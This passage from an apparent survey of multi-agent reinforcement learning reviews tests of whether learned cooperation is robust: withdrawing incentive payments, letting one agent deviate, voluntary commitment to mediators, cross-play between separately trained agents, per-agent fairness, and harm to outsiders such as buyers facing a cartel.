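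The same criticism applies to *D3C*, though less strongly. For the five-player game in which D3C beat ordinary learners, Gemp and colleagues used five validation runs to choose the sharing settings but left the underlying learner at its defaults. A fairer comparison would give the selfish learner as many trial runs as the new method and include a version without any gift action. A Schelling diagram can show beforehand whether the game is a social dilemma.

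### Withdraw the incentives and keep training

Even if a method beats a well-tuned baseline, the agents may stop cooperating once the payments end. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested this with a central planning agent. The planner sees what two players do and gives each a reward or penalty of up to 3 to try to raise their total game reward. Like a LIO agent, it calculates how a payment would change the players' next learning step.

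Each player learned only its probability of cooperating, which started at 25%. The planner was active for 4,000 episodes, and the players then continued to learn for another 4,000 without it. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the payoffs of the running example. The other two games kept the 3 for mutual cooperation and the 1 for mutual defection. In Chicken, defecting on a cooperator paid 3.5 and cooperating with a defector paid 2. In Stag Hunt, these payoffs were 2 and 0. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs:

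| Game | Without the planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

As with temporary gifts, cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, where it was already an equilibrium. The Chicken figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken, so some pairs were probably still moving away from cooperation when the test ended. A short withdrawal test can therefore make cooperation look more stable than it is.

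Agents may still need the planner's payments even when those payments are small. The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to penalising defection, which by then required smaller payments. A bonus of 1.1 for cooperating and a penalty of 1.1 for defecting give a player the same incentive to cooperate. But if the player cooperates 99% of the time, the bonus averages about 1.09 per round and the penalty about 0.01. The planner's payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore fell towards zero, yet cooperation collapsed without them.

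Agents can also continue to cooperate out of habit, as the recipient in the one-sided Escape Room did, so ending the payments is an informative test only if the agents keep learning and exploring afterwards. Any arrangement that works by changing the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma should fail this test, so a method can still be useful even if cooperation collapses.

The planner in these experiments could create reward from nothing, which sharing agents cannot do. When Baumann and colleagues allowed it only to move reward from one player to the other, mutual cooperation was 91.4% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 98.9% in Chicken and 69.2% in Stag Hunt. The mean and spread of the Stag Hunt figure are what one would expect if seven runs succeeded almost completely and three failed. The planner seems to have failed to learn the right transfer in those three runs, rather than to have reached a limit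 of redistribution, because it could have made hunting dominant by moving slightly more than 1 unit of reward from a forager to anyone who hunted alone. Baumann and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the planner needed to make mutual foraging less attractive and mutual hunting more attractive, which redistribution cannot do.

The figures near 99% also depend on the planner knowing the exact expected rewards. When it estimated them from play, mutual cooperation was 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, but still 96.0% in Stag Hunt. The planner also paid out four to eleven times as much. Cooperation seems to survive badly chosen payments much better when it is already an equilibrium, as it is in Stag Hunt.

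### Let one agent deviate

Another test keeps the payments in place, rather than withdrawing them from everyone, and lets a single agent look for a way to profit from the arrangement. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most research in the field skips this test, treating cooperation as a high total reward and letting agents share rewards and private information freely to reach it. Agents trained this way give up their own goals for the good of the group, so a selfish newcomer may be able to exploit them. For Ivanov and his colleagues, a result counts as cooperation only if it is also an equilibrium.

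In the running example, A has committed to give its partner a quarter of its reward, and has learned to cooperate with a partner that made the same commitment. A newcomer that has made no commitment then replaces the partner. If A has stopped learning, it keeps cooperating, so the newcomer defects and gets 4 while A gets 0.

If A is still learning, it starts to defect, because it no longer receives any of the other player's reward. The newcomer defects too, because cooperating would give A 3 and return only a quarter of that to the newcomer, which is less than the 1 it gains by defecting. Each earns 1 from the game, but A still hands over a quarter of its reward, so A ends up with 0.75 and the newcomer with 1.25. A would have kept its full 1 if its commitment had depended on the other player also signing.

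To test whether the cooperation is stable, researchers can fix the trained agents' policies, train a new selfish agent against them, and compare its reward with what it would earn by taking part. The experiments on agents that ignored a token protocol did not include this comparison.

Gemp and colleagues offer a proof that, in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, D3C agents do better than "mavericks" who refuse to share. Each player in the game tries to keep its loss low. With ten players, the paper's formulas give a loss of about 8.1 for each of nine cooperators and 9.9 for a single maverick, who would have lost only about 8.1 by joining them.

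This result depends heavily on the game. Here each player decides separately how to treat every other player, so the nine can cooperate among themselves and still defect on the tenth. Agents in Clean Up cannot single out a defector like this, because a clean river makes apples grow for everyone, including those who refused to help.

### Voluntary commitments and their limits

Ivanov and colleagues propose that agents choose whether to commit to a mediator, which then acts for them as in *CoopEval*. In the running example, the mediator could cooperate if both players commit and defect on behalf of a player who commits alone:

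| | B commits | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Committing is never worse than playing alone, and it is better if the other player also commits. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator and two selfish agents together in a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs. The agents learned to commit about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate rarely unless both had committed.

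Free-riding returns when a third player is added. In their public goods game, each of three players can contribute 1 unit, and the program doubles the contributions and divides them equally. Payoffs are measured relative to keeping the unit, so each player gets 1 if all contribute and 0 if none do. If the mediator contributes for any two players who commit, those two get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3. The third player prefers to stay out because 4/3 is more than the 1 it would get if all three contributed.

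The mediator can remove this advantage by cooperating less when someone is missing. If it contributes for each of two committed players with a probability of only 3/4, the outsider's expected payoff falls to 1, the same as from joining. The price is that each committed player gets 1/4 instead of 1/3. Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator to find such rules by adding two conditions to its goal. On average, committed agents must do at least as well as they would by leaving, and outsiders must do no better than they would by joining. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

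| Players | No mediator | Mediator that maximises its members' total | Mediator with the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With three players and a mediator without conditions, agents committed about two thirds of the time, as expected if two joined and one stayed out. In the larger groups, that mediator achieved almost nothing.

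Commitment length made an even bigger difference in a repeated version with three players. When agents could leave after every step, the average reward was 0.145 without the two conditions and 0.478 with them. When each commitment lasted ten steps, agents could not leave just before a tempting step, and they cooperated almost fully with or without the conditions, averaging 0.986 with them and 0.963 without.

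Voluntary commitment answers a good part of the criticism, since an agent joins only if it expects to benefit and gains little by staying out. It does not show that existing reward-sharing agents are safe from newcomers, because the mediator controls its members' actions instead of moving reward between them. Every agent must also trust the mediator, whose training uses all the agents' observations and rewards. Ivanov and colleagues considered only deviations by single agents, in games where the best outcome was obvious beforehand.

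A similar rule for reward sharing would reduce what members give when someone refuses to join. In the strictest version, the contract lapses after a single refusal. This leaves no free-riders, but one agent that keeps refusing can prevent the whole group from cooperating.

### Pair agents that trained separately

Cooperative agents can fail when paired with unfamiliar agents that are equally cooperative. Researchers usually test agents in *self-play*, with the partners they trained with. In *cross-play*, they pair agents from different training runs, which is closer to what happens when separate owners each build an agent.

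Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, compared the two in a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The players get the higher total when both choose Bach and the more equal result when both choose Stravinsky. Over many rounds, they can also alternate, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Each pattern is a reasonable way to cooperate, but both players have to follow the same one.

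In 40 training runs, LOLA agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 per round in self-play, because nearly every pair settled on one of these three patterns. In cross-play, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. Stastny and colleagues explain that LOLA tends to produce agents that punish departures from the pattern they learned. An agent that learned to alternate may therefore treat a partner that always picks Bach as a defector, and each then punishes the other.

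The researchers also trained agents that openly pursue a chosen measure of welfare and punish partners that don't. Some maximised the total reward, and others maximised a version of it that subtracts a penalty for inequality. The average rewards per round, with player A's first, were:

| Pairing | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
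| Both penalise inequality, trained together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the agents separately did little harm when they pursued the same goal, but two agents with different ideas of a good outcome got nothing. This problem does not appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because all the welfare measures that Stastny and colleagues considered favour mutual cooperation there. Success in that game is therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle a choice between several cooperative outcomes.

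*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) traces the failure to the agents' owners, who may reasonably disagree about what is fair and train their agents accordingly. In a symmetric game, the agents could settle this disagreement with something like a coin toss that favours neither side, but an asymmetric game has no such obvious compromise.

More flexible agents help, but they can be exploited. Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol in which each agent announces which welfare measures it will accept. The protocol picks at random from the measures both accept, and the agents fall back on a default if there are none. Suppose one measure favors the higher total payoff and the other favors the more equal outcome. If both agents accept both measures, A can expect about 3 and B about 1.5. A could then get about 4 by accepting only the first measure, or B could get about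 2 by accepting only the second. If both do this, they have no measure in common, and A gets about 1 and B about 0.3.

Reward sharing can remove the disagreement about concerts, although Stastny and colleagues did not test it. If both players keep a fraction $s$ of their reward and give the rest to the other, Bach yields $1 + 3s$ for A and $4 - 3s$ for B, while Stravinsky still gives each of them 2. Both players therefore prefer Bach when $s$ is between one third and two thirds. But as $s$ increases across that range, A's reward rises from 2 to 3 and B's falls from 3 to 2, so the players now have to agree on the share.

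Cross-play would also reveal problems with the division of labour in Clean Up. In each of two trained pairs, one agent may have learned to harvest while its partner cleans. If the two harvesters are then paired, neither may clean the river. This failure could not be predicted from the original pairs' total rewards.

### Compare what each agent gets

A small gain for the group can hide a large loss for one member. Gemp and colleagues give an example with two players who each choose a number and try to keep their own loss low. Player 1 loses $x_1^2$ and player 2 loses $x_2^2 - 1.1x_1^2$. Without sharing, both choose 0 and lose nothing. The total loss falls as player 1 makes $x_1$ larger, but player 1's own loss then grows without limit, while player 2 gains only slightly more than player 1 loses.

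D3C produced a much less extreme result, in which player 1 lost 1.079 and player 2 gained 1.162. Gemp and colleagues present this as a sign that their method avoids great inequality. The result is less unequal than the one from maximising the total, but the group gained only 0.083, and player 1 would have been better off without the arrangement, so its owner would have had good reason to refuse it.

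Researchers should therefore report each agent's reward after transfers next to what that agent would have earned without them. If a contract's proposer takes the whole surplus, every other agent would break even, while under D3C in this game, player 1 would earn less with transfers than without them. An average over all agents cannot distinguish these cases.

Equal rewards are not always the right target either. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied agents with unequal opportunities. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison, and B serves five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction:

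| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **A defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If B defects while A cooperates, A gets −3 and B gets −5. B has exploited A, but B would look like the victim if we compared the raw payoffs.

Such comparisons caused harm in a harvest game with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Inequity-averse agents received a penalty for earning less than others, and the low earners stopped moving in response. The high earners then collected the remaining apples and sustained their harvest over the episode, so they could score well on a sustainability measure even though half the group did nothing.

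Social value orientation led to a different problem, in which low earners targeted high earners with the knock-out beam because removing a richer agent from the game narrows the earnings gap. Both groups fired about equally often, and only separate figures for each group showed that the high earners spent more time out of play.

Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent against its own past results:

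$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where $e_i$ is a running measure of agent *i*'s recent reward, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. They also let agents with more influence have stronger social preferences, and had agents rely on information from those they could see. With these changes, low earners no longer stopped moving or singled out high earners, and agents of both types harvested more cooperatively.

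On the new scale, an agent whose recent reward has never risen above 0.1 gets the highest score when it reaches 0.1, even if other agents are preventing it from earning more. Detecting this interference still requires the absolute figures.

These experiments changed the agents' preferences without transferring reward between them, but reward exchange raises the same issue. If a high earner and a low earner each pick 100 apples and receive rewards of 150 and 50, giving each other half leaves both with 100. The result is equal, but the high earner gives up 50. Whether it should agree depends on how many apples it would have picked without the exchange.

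### Count the cost to outsiders

Cooperation within a group can harm those outside it. In the ten-player game with one maverick, the maverick loses 9 when everyone defects and about 9.9 when the other nine cooperate, so their agreement makes it worse off even though its own behavior hasn't changed. By contrast, the outsider in the three-player public goods game gets 1 when the mediator reduces its contributions, which is less than it would get by free riding but more than the 0 it would get if nobody cooperated.

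Gemp and colleagues simulated a case in which some conflict is meant to remain. Two parties with two candidates each compete in an election that only one party can win. Candidates who attack a colleague from their own party damage the party's chances, so the candidates within each party face a Prisoner's Dilemma. After 1,000 training steps, D3C candidates gave a weight of about 0.46 each to their own loss and their colleague's, and about 0.04 to each rival's. They had formed two teams, and the parties still competed with each other.

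That result is sensible for an election. But when one side's gain is the other's loss, a party that learns to cooperate on its own gains entirely at its rival's expense. Counting only that party's rewards would make this look like a success, even though the total for all four candidates would not have changed.

Markets raise a similar concern. When producers in a simulated market share their rewards, as in the experiments of Belzner and colleagues, each has less reason to increase output, because doing so lowers the price the others receive. If they restrict output as a result, buyers pay more, and the producers' higher total reward comes from acting as a cartel. The experiment would need to include the buyers' losses to show whether anyone but the producers had gained.
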